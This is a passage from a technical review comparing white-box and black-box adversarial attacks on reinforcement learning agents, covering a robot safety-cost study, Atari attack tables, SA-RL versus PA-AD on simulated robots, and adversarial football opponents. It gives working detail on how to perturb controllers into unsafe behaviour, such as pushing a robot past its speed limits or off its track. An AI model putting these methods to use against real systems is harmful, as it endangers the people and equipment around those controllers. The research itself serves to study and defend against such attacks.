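Since 2025, some researchers have studied policies and attacks that both rely on recorded behavior. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked policies trained by imitation, including diffusion policies and transformers. Most were highly vulnerable, even to perturbations computed on a policy trained with a different imitation algorithm. These policies learned from demonstrations instead of reward, so the results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning agents.

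A more direct comparison comes from *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*. In its simulated tasks, the attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes of safe behavior and then collects 12,000 steps of its own in a matching environment. It trains three models:

- a score that separates states in the recordings from states that the attacker's own learner reaches;
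- a surrogate policy, which is that learner after training;
- a dynamics model, which predicts the next observation from the current one and an action.

The attacker looks for a perturbation that makes the surrogate choose an action whose predicted result has a high score. A high score means that the result looks unlike the safe recordings.

The team also ran the attack, with and without access to the victim's gradients, on a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. The robot's safety cost is the percentage of steps in which it breaks a speed or turning limit, counting any steps it fails to drive after leaving the track. The other attack in the table, MAD-MSE-PGD, is designed to change the chosen action as much as possible.

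| Attack at ε = 0.1 | Network that supplies the gradient | Mean safety cost | Runs that left the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD-MSE-PGD | victim | 83.9% | 5 of 5 |
| MAD-MSE-PGD | surrogate | 34.7% | 4 of 10 |
| Demonstration-guided | victim | 81.9% | 5 of 5 |
| Demonstration-guided | surrogate | 65.2% | 17 of 19 |
| Random perturbation | none | 8.0% | 0 of 5 |
| No attack | none | 9.0% | 0 of 20 |

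If damage is measured as the rise in cost above 9.0%, MAD-MSE-PGD retains 34% of its white-box damage without the victim's gradients, a loss of 49 points. The demonstration-guided attack retains 77%, a loss of 17 points. A likely reason is that MAD-MSE-PGD relies entirely on the surrogate to predict which changes alter the action, while the demonstration-guided attack also uses two other models to steer it towards higher cost.

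The 17-point difference could be chance (p = 0.24), but with only five white-box runs, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Both white-box attacks sent the robot off the track every time, so they may have done close to the most damage possible. The attacker also altered the 130 numbers that the victim receives after the robot's software compresses the camera image. That requires access to the robot's perception system, which is much more than watching it drive.

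An attack can also raise safety cost sharply while barely lowering return. On the simulated driving task, the largest perturbations raised the mean safety cost per episode from 0.01 to 11.93 but lowered return by only about 4%, so researchers who measured only return would have concluded that the attack failed.

### Does a more faithful copy make a stronger attack?

Fidelity measures how often a stand-in and the victim choose the same action, but an attack relies on the gradient of the stand-in's loss, which can differ completely from the victim's even when their actions match. Suppose that two pixels always have the same brightness in normal play, and that the victim uses only the left one while the stand-in uses only the right one. The two agree on every screen in normal play. But the victim's gradient is (1, 0) and the stand-in's is (0, 1), so the gradient-alignment ratio ρ is zero. The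 attack fails because it changes only the right pixel, which the victim ignores.

In Zhao and colleagues' Atari experiments, the Pong agent failed under a perturbation one fifth as large as the Space Invaders agent did. This was probably because the Pong agent was more fragile, not because their predictor was more accurate on Pong, since noise was about as damaging as the attack on both games. In their CartPole experiments, FGSM and PGD changed the victim's action more often than noise of the same size did, without lowering its return much further.

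Inkawhich and colleagues' psychic doesn't choose actions, yet on Breakout it did about as much damage as their imitator. The imitator did no more damage than a surrogate trained without observing the victim. Chen and colleagues found on CartPole that agents trained separately with the same algorithm behave quite differently, while an imitation copy of a PPO agent had nearly the same action probabilities as the original in 97% of states. If this also holds on Atari, the imitator was a closer copy of the victim than the surrogate was, but that didn't make its attacks more damaging.

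The 2026 robot study varied the quality of the attacker's models more directly, by adding noise or random behavior to the recordings. This made the errors of the surrogate and the dynamics model up to 100 times larger. On one task, the attack did between 0.71 and 1.25 times as much damage as with clean recordings. On a second task, damage fell in 14 of 15 settings, and on a third it ranged from 0.16 to 25 times the damage with clean recordings. The 25-fold increase was from a low baseline, because the attack with clean recordings did less damage than random noise at the smaller budgets on that task.

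An accurate surrogate did not guarantee damage either. The surrogate fitted victims trained to resist perturbations about as well as it fitted the undefended victim. Yet at ε = 0.10 on the first of those tasks, the mean safety cost was 96.8 for the undefended victim and 0.8 for the best-defended one. An attacker who checked only how well the surrogate predicted the victim could not have told those two victims apart.

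## Side-by-side tables for nine attacks on Atari agents

Two attacks on the same wheeled robot did 49 and 17 points less damage without the victim's gradients, so the reduction from not having the weights depends partly on the attack. To find out how much, researchers have to run many attacks on the same agents, each with and without the weights. In February 2026, He and colleagues did this with nine attacks on six Atari games, against victims trained with DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO.

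All the victims use the same network that Huang and colleagues used in 2017. Each perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.5, or about 0.009 per pixel if the attacker spreads the change evenly. Each result is an average over ten runs.

In the black-box condition, the attacker trains a surrogate on the unattacked game and computes every attack on it. The surrogate has a different architecture from the victim's and is trained with A2C for Pong, ACER for Chopper Command and Seaquest, and ACKTR for Qbert. Because the attacker lacks the victim's weights, algorithm and architecture at once, we can't tell from these results how much each contributes to the gap between white-box and black-box damage.

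The nine attacks are:

- FGSM, applied to every frame;
- Skip, which applies FGSM to only some of the frames;
- S-T (strategically timed), which acts only when the victim strongly prefers its best action to its worst;
- EDGE, which picks out important moments and uses Carlini and Wagner's attack;
- PA-AD, AdvRL-GAN, TSGE and PIA, which all train an adversary by reinforcement learning (PA-AD's adversary, for example, learns which way to push the victim's action);
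- AAT (advantage-based adversarial transformer), He and colleagues' own attack.

AAT learns from 40,000 recorded episodes of other attacks, 8,000 each from FGSM, Skip, S-T, EDGE and random noise. The attacker records them on the victim in the white-box condition and on surrogates in the black-box condition. Two networks first estimate the advantage A of each recorded perturbation, meaning how much more harm it did than usual in that situation. AAT then shrinks A to A / (1 + λ|A|), which stays between −1/λ and 1/λ, so that one large overestimate can't dominate. For example, if λ were 1, advantages of 0.1 and 10 would become 0.09 and 0.91. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, looks back over 5, 10 and 20 steps in parallel and learns which perturbation goes with which advantage. Its training loss penalizes large perturbations and any difference between the action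 the attacker wants and the one the attacked network takes. During the attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available in the current situation, and the transformer outputs a perturbation to match.

### Nine attacks in three games

The table gives normalized drops in return for the DQN victims in three of the six games. The return floor is −21 in Pong and zero in the other two. Each cell shows the white-box drop, the black-box drop and, in brackets, the gap in percentage points, calculated from the unrounded drops.

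| Attack | Breakout | Pong | Chopper Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90% → 67% (24) | 98% → 4% (95) | 89% → 43% (45) |
| Skip | 91% → 75% (16) | 94% → 4% (89) | 78% → 18% (60) |
| S-T | 84% → 81% (3) | 92% → 4% (88) | 67% → 23% (44) |
| EDGE | 88% → 84% (4) | 96% → 71% (25) | 75% → 43% (32) |
| PA-AD | 87% → 72% (15) | 100% → 74% (26) | 78% → 75% (3) |
| AdvRL-GAN | 91% → 89% (2) | 79% → 82% (−3) | 59% → 48% (11) |
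| TSGE | 98% → 88% (10) | 86% → 77% (9) | 75% → 56% (19) |
| PIA | 90% → 85% (5) | 91% → 73% (18) | 76% → 53% (23) |
| AAT | 98% → 92% (6) | 100% → 93% (6) | 89% → 84% (4) |

In Pong, FGSM does 95 points less damage without access to the victim, while AdvRL-GAN does the same damage either way. This gap between white-box and black-box damage also depends on the game. For S-T, it is 3 points in Breakout and 88 in Pong. Averaged over the nine attacks, the gap is 9 points in Breakout, 27 in Chopper Command and 39 in Pong. Averaged over the three games, it is 55 points for FGSM, 6 for AAT and 4 for AdvRL-GAN. These averages poorly predict the gap for a particular attack and game, because a game that widens the gap for one attack can narrow it for another. For example, PA-AD has a much larger gap in Pong than in Chopper Command, while TSGE has a larger one in Chopper Command.

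A real attacker would pick whichever attack works best. For an attacker who has the DQN victim's weights, that is TSGE in Breakout, PA-AD in Pong and FGSM in Chopper Command. For one who doesn't, it is AAT in all three games. The best white-box attack beats the best black-box attack by only 5 to 7 points. The gap may be understated in Breakout and Pong, where the best white-box attacks already do 98% and 100% of the possible damage. In Chopper Command the best white-box attack is a little further from that limit, but the gap is no larger.

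The best of the nine attacks may still do much less damage than an attacker with the weights could. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of attack can matter even when every attacker has the weights. They attacked PPO controllers for two simulated four-legged robots. On one robot, with the same perturbation limit for every attack, random noise lowered the average reward per step by 1.5%, FGSM by 13%, 20-step PGD by 26%, and their own attack, which learns which parts of the observation to perturb, by 34%. A comparison that used only FGSM on this robot would therefore miss more than half of the damage that an attacker with the weights can do. They didn't test black-box attacks, so their results don't measure the gap between white-box and black-box damage.

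### Where the black-box attack did more damage

For the three games in the table, He and colleagues report 108 pairs of results (nine attacks on four victims in each game). The black-box attack did more damage in four of those pairs, all in Pong.

| Attack and victim in Pong | White-box return | Black-box return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA-AD on TRPO | −9.98 | −13.86 | −9.3 points |
| PA-AD on PPO | −10.08 | −15.67 | −13.3 points |
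| AdvRL-GAN on DQN | −12.44 | −13.56 | −2.7 points |
| AdvRL-GAN on A3C | −11.18 | −11.36 | −0.4 points |

Variation between runs could easily explain the last row. The two PA-AD differences are about 3.4 and 4.5 standard errors, if the reported spreads are standard deviations over ten runs, so they probably have another cause. The white-box adversaries may have trained badly. FGSM with access to the weights pushed the same PPO victim down to −19.56, so white-box PA-AD did far less damage than an attack with that access can do. In the same game, PA-AD has gaps of +26 points on the DQN victim and +25 on the A3C victim, so the gap depends on the victim even when the attack and game are the same.

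### Why some attacks survive the switch to a surrogate

He and colleagues say FGSM and its relatives collapse because the surrogate's gradients don't match the way the victim makes decisions and because the perturbations overfit the surrogate. They say AAT succeeds partly because it shrinks extreme advantages, which should keep errors in the surrogate from misdirecting the attack.

The paper's ablation suggests that the shrinking accounts for little of AAT's lead over FGSM. Against the DQN victims, the full version of AAT caused black-box drops of 92% in Breakout, 93% in Pong and 84% in Chopper Command. AAT trained with ordinary advantages still caused drops of 90%, 91% and 81%, while FGSM caused drops of 67%, 4% and 43%.

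The quality of the recordings seems to matter more than whether they come from the victim or a surrogate. In another test, AAT learned from 20,000 episodes of a single attack instead of 40,000 episodes of five. It then lowered the DQN victim's return by 71% to 86% in Pong and 48% to 59% in Chopper Command, depending on which attack was recorded. If these are white-box results, as seems likely, the poorer recordings reduced AAT's effect by 14 to 40 percentage points, while recording a surrogate instead of the victim reduced it by only 4 to 6. Both the number and the variety of the recordings changed in this test, so their effects can't be separated. Recordings of failed attacks are nearly useless. In Seaquest, AAT lowered the DQN victim's return by 85% after learning from episodes in which FGSM had removed more than 80% of the reward, but by only 2.5% after learning from random attacks that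 had mostly done little harm.

In Pong and Qbert, AAT did similar damage whether it used recordings from one, two or three surrogate algorithms, although it took longer to reach a stable level with more than one.

The Pong surrogate used A2C, a close relative of A3C, but this didn't help black-box FGSM, which achieved only 1.8% of the possible damage on the A3C victim, the same as on TRPO and PPO. Based on the ordering in Huang and colleagues' 2017 Atari experiment, one would expect far more damage on A3C. The difference may be due to architecture, since their surrogates shared the victim's architecture and the surrogates here do not.

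### Identical means in the other three games

The results for Seaquest, Qbert and Space Invaders have a problem. The white-box and black-box means are identical to two decimal places in 98 of the 108 pairs, but the standard deviations differ. For example, the A3C victim in Seaquest has a return of 65.42 ± 3.07 under white-box FGSM and 65.42 ± 7.32 under black-box FGSM.

| Game | Identical means | Pairs that differ |
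|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 27 of 36 | all nine attacks on DQN |
| Qbert | 36 of 36 | none |
| Space Invaders | 35 of 36 | AAT on DQN |

Independent runs would almost never produce 98 pairs with matching means. Even if the two versions of an attack did equal damage, with standard deviations of 3 and 6 over ten runs, the chance of their means agreeing to two decimals would be about 1 in 500 for a single pair. These 98 pairs can't be used to measure the gap between white-box and black-box damage, and including them in an average would add 98 zeros.

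The paper by He and colleagues does not explain the repeated means. Its submission history showed no revisions as of 25 February 2026, two days after the paper was submitted.

The ablation gives a second set of black-box results for AAT, and in these games they mostly disagree with the main tables. For the A3C victims:

| Game | White-box return | Black-box return, main table | Black-box return, ablation | Gap using the ablation |
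|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 20.22 | 20.22 | 70.89 | 1.8 points |
| Qbert | 60.22 | 60.22 | 478.35 | 1.9 points |
| Space Invaders | 51.26 | 51.26 | 126.31 | 6.3 points |

The white-box returns in the ablation match the main tables in all six games. The black-box returns also match in Breakout, Pong and Chopper Command, apart from one difference of half a point. The simplest explanation for the mismatch in the other three games is that someone copied white-box means into the black-box columns by mistake, but only He and colleagues could confirm that. If the ablation is right, AAT's gap is small in those three games as well. The other eight attacks have no second set of results, so their missing gaps can't be recovered.

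The DQN column for Seaquest looks usable, because the white-box and black-box values differ for all nine attacks and the ablation reports the same black-box return for AAT. The gaps range from 3 points for AAT to 11 for FGSM. They may be small because both versions of every attack do at least 86% of the possible damage, which leaves little room for a difference.

The Qbert table gives the PPO victim a return of 2,458.68 without an attack, but the text gives 24,583.68. With the ablation's figures, AAT's gap on that victim is 20 points when normalized by the table's return and 2 points when normalized by the text's. The reported spreads are also hard to interpret. Qbert awards points in multiples of 25, so an average over ten single games would be a multiple of 2.5, which 50.56 is not. Each run must cover several games, or the returns must be scaled in a way the paper doesn't describe.

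### Simulated robots

He and colleagues also attacked agents in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks. Both the victims and the surrogates used A3C and D4PG, a distributed version of DDPG. It is unclear whether each victim and its surrogate were trained with the same algorithm. If they were, the attacker knew much more than in the Atari experiments, and perhaps lacked only the victim's weights and experience. The Control Suite and Atari results shouldn't be pooled.

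Most of the robot results appear only in charts, but a table gives both victims' returns under AAT on five tasks. The victims scored 5 to 119 points under the white-box attack and 28 to 138 under the black-box one. For each victim and task, the score was 15 to 88 points higher under the black-box attack. If the victims scored a perfect 1,000 without an attack, those gaps are 1.5% to 8.8% of the original score, and lower original scores would make the percentages larger. FGSM lost much more of its effect in the black-box setting, especially on Humanoid, Pendulum and Walker.

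### Comparison with results from 2022

In *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Yu and Sun tested three of the same attacks on A3C agents in the same three games. Their black-box versions also used surrogates with a different architecture. The table compares the gaps for A3C victims in percentage points, at the largest perturbation limit they tested for each attack.

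| Attack | Breakout, 2022 | Breakout, 2026 | Pong, 2022 | Pong, 2026 | Chopper Command, 2022 | Chopper Command, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28 | 22 | 97 | 97 | 47 | 45 |
| Skip | 15 | 15 | 88 | 94 | 36 | 56 |
| S-T | 1 | 3 | 82 | 73 | 54 | 45 |

The pattern is much the same. The gaps are small in Breakout and larger in Chopper Command, and the black-box attacks fail almost completely in Pong. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from one team's particular agents. The close match in Breakout is a little surprising because Yu and Sun allowed a change of at most 0.0005 per pixel there, far below the 2026 limit, and a larger budget usually helps a transfer attack come closer to a white-box one. He and colleagues don't list separate perturbation settings for the eight rival attacks, so it is hard to tell how different the budgets were.

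Results for Carlini and Wagner's attack, however, differ between papers. In Yu and Sun's experiments, it did 96% of the possible damage in Pong when the attacker had the victim's weights and almost none otherwise. EDGE, a method by He and colleagues that uses the same attack at selected moments, still did 66% of the possible damage to the A3C victim without the weights.

In Xiao and colleagues' Pong experiments, by contrast, transfer attacks did as much damage as white-box FGSM. Their surrogates differed from the victim at most in the number of filters, which again suggests that architecture matters. But Inkawhich and colleagues' imitator worked well in Pong despite its different architecture, so a mismatch doesn't always make the attack fail. Their victims, budgets and ways of training the surrogate all differed from those in the 2022 and 2026 papers.

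Yu and Sun designed AdvRL-GAN. Their version needs no surrogate because it trains against the victim for 800,000 steps, with the negative of the victim's reward as its own. It never uses the victim's weights, but it does need to know which action the victim ranks lowest in each situation. Unlike Yu and Sun, He and colleagues trained their black-box version on a surrogate.

| AdvRL-GAN's access | Breakout | Pong | Chopper Command |
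|---|---|---|---|
| Trains against the victim's outputs (2022) | 89% | 79% | 46% |
| Trains on a surrogate (2026, "black-box") | 88% | 77% | 51% |
| Has full access to the victim (2026, "white-box") | 98% | 77% | 64% |

These are normalized return drops for A3C victims. Training the attack on a surrogate did about as much damage as training it on the victim, though the agents and perturbation sizes differed between the papers. Since the original method doesn't use the victim's weights, the gap between the two 2026 rows may mostly reflect the benefit of training on the victim. That would help explain why AdvRL-GAN has such small gaps.

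AdvRL-GAN may also benefit from concentrating its changes on important objects. Yu and Sun found that FGSM changed the whole screen, while AdvRL-GAN concentrated on the paddle and ball in Breakout and on the victim's paddle in Pong. Any competent Pong agent has to track its own paddle, whatever its architecture. In Pong, AdvRL-GAN's average change per pixel was about a twentieth of FGSM's at the larger limit, yet it did 79% of the possible damage, compared with 3% for FGSM computed on a surrogate. However, AdvRL-GAN has no fixed cap on the change to a single pixel, so part of its advantage may come from changing a few pixels a lot.

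Yu and Sun's numbers also need some caution. Yu and Sun report no spreads, and one white-box return in Pong is −22.00, which is below the lowest possible score. They say every result averages ten trials, but Chopper Command awards points in hundreds, so an average of ten games should be a multiple of 10. AdvRL-GAN's return in that game is 1,766.7, which would fit an average over three, six or nine games.

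## Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning

Yu and Sun's AdvRL-GAN learns from reward which mistakes do the most damage, without access to the victim's weights. FGSM uses the weights but doesn't plan ahead. Isolating the effect of access to the weights requires comparing attackers that both plan ahead, and two papers from 2021 make that comparison possible on four simulated robots.

### The victim as part of the environment

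Zhang and colleagues start from the observation that a victim with fixed weights behaves like any other part of the world. If the true state is s and the attacker shows the victim a false state ŝ, the next state s′ follows with probability

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

where π is the victim's policy, p describes the environment, and the sum runs over the victim's actions a. From the attacker's side this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the "action" is the choice of ŝ and the reward is the negative of the victim's. The attacker doesn't have to know π or p, because it can learn from samples:

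1. The adversary, a neural network, reads the true observation and outputs a perturbation.
2. The attacker clips the perturbation to the budget ε and shows the victim the result.
3. The victim acts, and the environment returns a reward r.
4. The attacker records −r as the adversary's reward.
5. After a batch of steps, a standard algorithm such as PPO updates the adversary.

Problems of this kind have an optimal solution under mild conditions, so a strongest possible attack exists for any fixed victim that reacts only to its current observation. An attacker with unlimited practice could find it without ever seeing the weights. In theory, then, the weights save practice but don't make the strongest attack any stronger. (Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks for their own adversary, since a neural network trained for a limited time may fall short.)

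They also show that some weaknesses have nothing to do with neural networks. In a small grid world, their victim follows a lookup table and reaches its target every time when it isn't attacked. An adversary that can only misreport the victim's position by one cell repeatedly leads it into a trap. A lookup table has no gradient to exploit. The attack works because the victim's plan depends on knowing where it is.

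One-step attacks can miss such opportunities even with full access to the weights. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, prove this for four common objectives: suppressing the best action, forcing the worst one, minimizing the Q-value, and changing the policy as much as possible. An example modeled on one of their proofs, with invented numbers, shows why. The victim can stop and collect 8 points, or continue to a second move, which earns 10 points if it is good and nothing if it is bad. The attacker can shift each of the victim's probabilities by 0.3.

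| Attack | Chance of continuing | Chance of a good second move | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.9 | 8.7 |
| Suppress the favored action at each step | 0.4 | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| Plan over both steps | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.0 |

The planner makes the victim more likely to take its favored first action, because the attack on the second move makes continuing a bad idea. It does almost twice as much damage under the same limits (2.7 points compared with 1.5).

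### PA-AD adds the victim's gradient

Sun and colleagues designed PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director) to combine planning with access to the victim's weights. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning to minimize the victim's reward, chooses which way to push the victim's behavior. An "actor", which isn't trained, then uses the victim's gradient to find a perturbation that pushes the behavior in that direction.

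Against a DQN agent, the director names a target action â. The actor then searches within the budget for the false state s̃ that maximizes

π(â | s̃) − max π(a | s̃), with the maximum over all actions other than â

Here π(a | s̃) is a softmax over the Q-values. A positive result means the victim takes the target action. Against a robot controller with continuous actions, the actor instead moves the victim's action as close as possible to the director's target.

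Sun and colleagues prove that there is always a strongest attack among those that push the policy as far as the budget allows in some direction. The director therefore only has to choose the direction. On Atari, it chooses among at most 18 actions, while the adversary of Zhang and colleagues, which Sun and colleagues call SA-RL, has to output a change for every pixel. Both attackers can watch states, actions and rewards while the victim plays, and neither knows the environment's dynamics. Their access differs mainly in whether they can see the victim's network.

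### What the weights add on simulated robots

The two papers report attacks on the same PPO controllers under the same ℓ∞ limits, with results averaged over 50 episodes. They also include two matching one-step attacks. The first, MaxDiff, uses the victim's gradient to change the victim's action as much as possible. For the second, a version of Inkawhich and colleagues' snooping attack, Zhang and colleagues ran MaxDiff on an imitator that had the victim's architecture and was trained on 100 recorded episodes.

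The table gives the return lost as a percentage of the return without an attack. A loss above 100% means the robot ended up with negative reward.

| Robot | ε | Random noise | MaxDiff on an imitator | MaxDiff on the victim | SA-RL (plans, no weights) | PA-AD (plans, has weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 34% | 29% | 55% | 80% | 95% |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 33% | 38% | 36% | 76% | 82% |
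| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 23% | 77% | 74% | 109% | 105% |
| Ant | 0.15 | 7% | 36% | 69% | 115% | 145% |

SA-RL does more damage than MaxDiff on all four robots, even when MaxDiff has the victim's weights. The four attacks also give two estimates of what the weights add and two of what planning adds, in percentage points and calculated from the unrounded losses:

| Robot | Weights, one-step attackers | Weights, planning attackers | Planning, without weights | Planning, with weights |
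|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 26 | 15 | 50 | 39 |
| Walker2d | −2 | 6 | 38 | 46 |
| HalfCheetah | −3 | −4 | 32 | 31 |
| Ant | 34 | 30 | 80 | 76 |

Planning adds more damage than access to the weights does on every robot. Access to the weights adds a lot of damage on Ant and Hopper and almost none on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and this pattern is much the same whether or not the attacker plans. Among the planners, SA-RL does 0.84 times as much damage as PA-AD on Hopper, 0.92 times on Walker2d, 1.04 times on HalfCheetah and 0.79 times on Ant. Subtracting the damage from noise lowers the ratio to 0.75 on Hopper and 0.87 on Walker2d and barely changes the others.

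Sun and colleagues attribute the large gap on Ant to its 111-number observation, which gives SA-RL far more outputs to learn. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hopper has the second-largest gap but the shortest observation, with 11 numbers.

The negative gap on HalfCheetah is about 5.7 standard errors, too large to be explained by luck in the 50 test episodes. PA-AD can in principle find an attack at least as strong as SA-RL's, so its training must have failed to find one. All these gaps come from one victim per robot and the strongest adversary each team found, out of 100 to 200 attempts for SA-RL and 50 for PA-AD.

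Comparison with MaxDiff may also overstate the benefit of planning, because MaxDiff ignores reward. Robust Sarsa (RS) is a stronger one-step attack. It learns a Q-function from the victim's recorded behavior, then looks for a perturbation that makes the victim choose an action with a low Q-value. RS reduced the robots' return by 75%, 70%, 93% and 95%, in the order of the table, and SA-RL beats it by only 5 to 20 percentage points. Much of the apparent benefit of planning therefore comes from estimating accurately how much each mistake lowers the return. RS still assumes that the victim will act normally after the current step, while a trained adversary can set up several mistakes in a row.

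The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) lists RS among the ways to extend gradient attacks to a black-box setting, since RS learns its Q-function from trajectories alone. But the attack also needs the gradient of the victim's action with respect to the perturbation, and computing that gradient requires the victim's policy network or a copy of it.

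An attacker who has the agent's weights may still do little damage. Zhang and colleagues also tested an older method that uses the gradient of a value function. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, it did less damage than random noise.

### Victims trained to resist perturbations

Access to the weights matters much more against some defended victims. SA-PPO trains a controller so that small changes to its observations barely alter its actions. The training doesn't use SA-RL or PA-AD, so comparing the two attacks on this controller favors neither.

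| Robot | SA-PPO return, no attack | Return under SA-RL | Return under PA-AD | Retained share, SA-PPO | Retained share, undefended PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 | 1,076 | 856 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 | 2,908 | 1,042 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,028 | 2,512 | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| Ant | 4,292 | 2,511 | −1,296 | 0.32 | 0.79 |

On three of the four robots, an attacker without the weights does at most about half as much damage as PA-AD. One likely reason is that SA-RL learns by trial and error, so it has little to learn from if most perturbations have no visible effect on the victim. PA-AD can calculate which perturbation moves the action furthest, however small the movement. PA-AD drives the SA-PPO controller for Ant to negative reward, while SA-RL leaves 59% of its return intact, so tests with SA-RL alone would have made the controller look fairly safe.

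Results are harder to interpret when the victim trained against one of these two attacks, because it has learned to cope with that attack and the comparison no longer isolates the effect of access to the weights. ATLA, the defense that Zhang and colleagues propose, alternates between training the agent and training an SA-RL adversary. On Walker2d, the strongest ATLA agent lost 5% of its return to SA-RL and 68% to PA-AD. Sun and colleagues trained agents against PA-AD instead, and their Hopper agent lost 56% of its return to SA-RL and 27% to PA-AD.

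### How much practice the adversaries need

To compare computing time, Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL and PA-AD for 2 million environment steps each on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and for 5 million on Ant. PA-AD finished sooner, for example in 3.76 hours on Ant, compared with 4.88 for SA-RL. Those step counts may not apply to the main results, because the SA-RL scores there match those already published by Zhang and colleagues, who don't say how long they trained their adversaries.

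PA-AD is also stronger than SA-RL before training. Its actor pushes the victim's behavior as far as the budget allows from the first step, so an untrained PA-AD adversary performs roughly like MaxDiff, while an untrained SA-RL adversary performs like random noise. On CartPole, where the observation has only four numbers, the two attacks ended up equally strong, as the theory predicts when both are trained enough, but PA-AD got there faster.

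Most SA-RL adversaries fail. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL and PA-AD adversaries on Walker2d with 216 combinations of settings. Only one SA-RL adversary lowered the return to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the 4,472 that the victim earns without an attack. About 10% of the PA-AD adversaries lowered it to between 500 and 1,000, and another 10% to between 1,000 and 2,000. The published SA-RL scores therefore apply to an attacker who can start over many times. If each attempt takes 2 million steps, 100 attempts take 200 million, which is feasible with a private copy of the victim but probably not against a live system.

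SA-RL hardly worked on Atari. Sun and colleagues trained both kinds of adversary for 5 million frames against DQN victims and 10 million against A2C victims, then tested each attack over 1,000 episodes.

| Game and victim | ε (ℓ∞) | No attack | Random noise | FGSM on the victim | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
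| Freeway, DQN | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Breakout, A2C | 0.0005 | 356 | 355 | 86 | 353 | 44 |
| Alien, A2C | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,629 | 1,062 | 1,661 | 507 |

In Pong, SA-RL took about 2% of the points at stake, while FGSM, a simple one-step attack, took 74% and PA-AD took all of them. Planning gave SA-RL an advantage on the robots even without access to the agent's weights, but not in Pong.

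These tiny budgets may explain part of the failure. The Pong limit is a twentieth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so a partly trained adversary can't cause a mistake by luck and learn from it. On the game BankHeist, with a budget of 3/255 (roughly 60 times the Pong limit), SA-RL began to work and lowered an A2C agent's return by 24%. Noise lowered it by 13%, FGSM by 43% and PA-AD by 77%.

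An adversary trained without the weights can succeed on images. AdvRL-GAN did so in Pong, although it has no fixed cap on the change to a single pixel. An attacker without the weights could also run PA-AD on a surrogate, as He and colleagues did in 2026. The table does show that 5 to 10 million frames were too few for an adversary that has to learn the right change for every pixel from reward alone.

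### Forcing a chosen behavior

Some trained adversaries aim for a particular behavior instead of a low return. *RAT* (2024) uses preference-based reinforcement learning to learn a goal from people's judgments about which behavior they prefer. A separate "intention policy" represents this goal, and the adversary perturbs the victim's observations to steer the victim towards it.

*Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) describes an adversary that learns to drive the victim to a goal the attacker chooses. The adversary alters the victim's motor commands rather than its observations, and the attacker needs a working copy or a surrogate of both the victim and its environment. According to the paper, a sequence of changes that leads to the goal is hard to find with ordinary optimization, even with information from the victim, so the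 attacker uses reinforcement learning.

The normalized return drop is a poor measure for either attack. A robot that walks to the wrong place may still earn most of its reward, while one that falls over loses its reward without doing what the attacker wanted. Comparing these attacks with and without access to the weights would require counting how often each attacker reaches its goal.

### An opponent that reads the victim's network

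An attacker can also take part in the game. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, trained adversaries to play against a victim in Google Research Football, a simulated football game in which each agent controls a team of 11. The adversary changes the true state of the game, which the victim sees correctly, and no ε limits what the adversary may do. The results therefore can't be combined with the gaps between white-box and black-box attacks that perturb observations.

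"White-box" also has a different meaning here. The adversary doesn't compute gradients through the victim. It receives information from the victim's network as extra input at each step and learns by reinforcement learning how to use it. Casper and colleagues compared four versions:

- a black-box control, which sees only the game;
- one that also sees the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of how well the game is going;
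- one that sees the activations in the last layer of the victim's network;
- one that sees all of these.

Casper and colleagues trained each version for 50 million steps against 20 victims. The two versions that read the activations were the strongest, and after 5 million steps they played as well as the control did after 50 million. All three white-box versions finished stronger than the control, with one-sided p-values of 0.006 for actions and value, 0.00001 for activations, and 0.00002 for everything together. They show the final strength, in net points per game, only as curves.

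Some of this gain does not depend on the weights. An attacker who could query a copy of the victim during the match would have its action probabilities, because they are outputs. These probabilities also show what the victim is about to do, which would help any opponent. An attacker would normally need the network itself to compute the victim's internal activations.

The advantage was much less clear when Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman used such adversaries to train more robust agents. In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained HalfCheetah and Hopper controllers while adversaries disturbed the controllers' motor commands. They trained 40 agents of each type, kept the 20 best, and tested them without an adversary on 64 combinations of altered body mass and friction.

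| Robot | Mean reward, no adversary | Mean reward, black-box adversaries | Mean reward, white-box adversaries | p, white-box against no adversary | p, white-box against black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 902 | 914 | 1,019 | 0.085 | 0.111 |
| Hopper | 673 | 645 | 716 | 0.095 | 0.009 |

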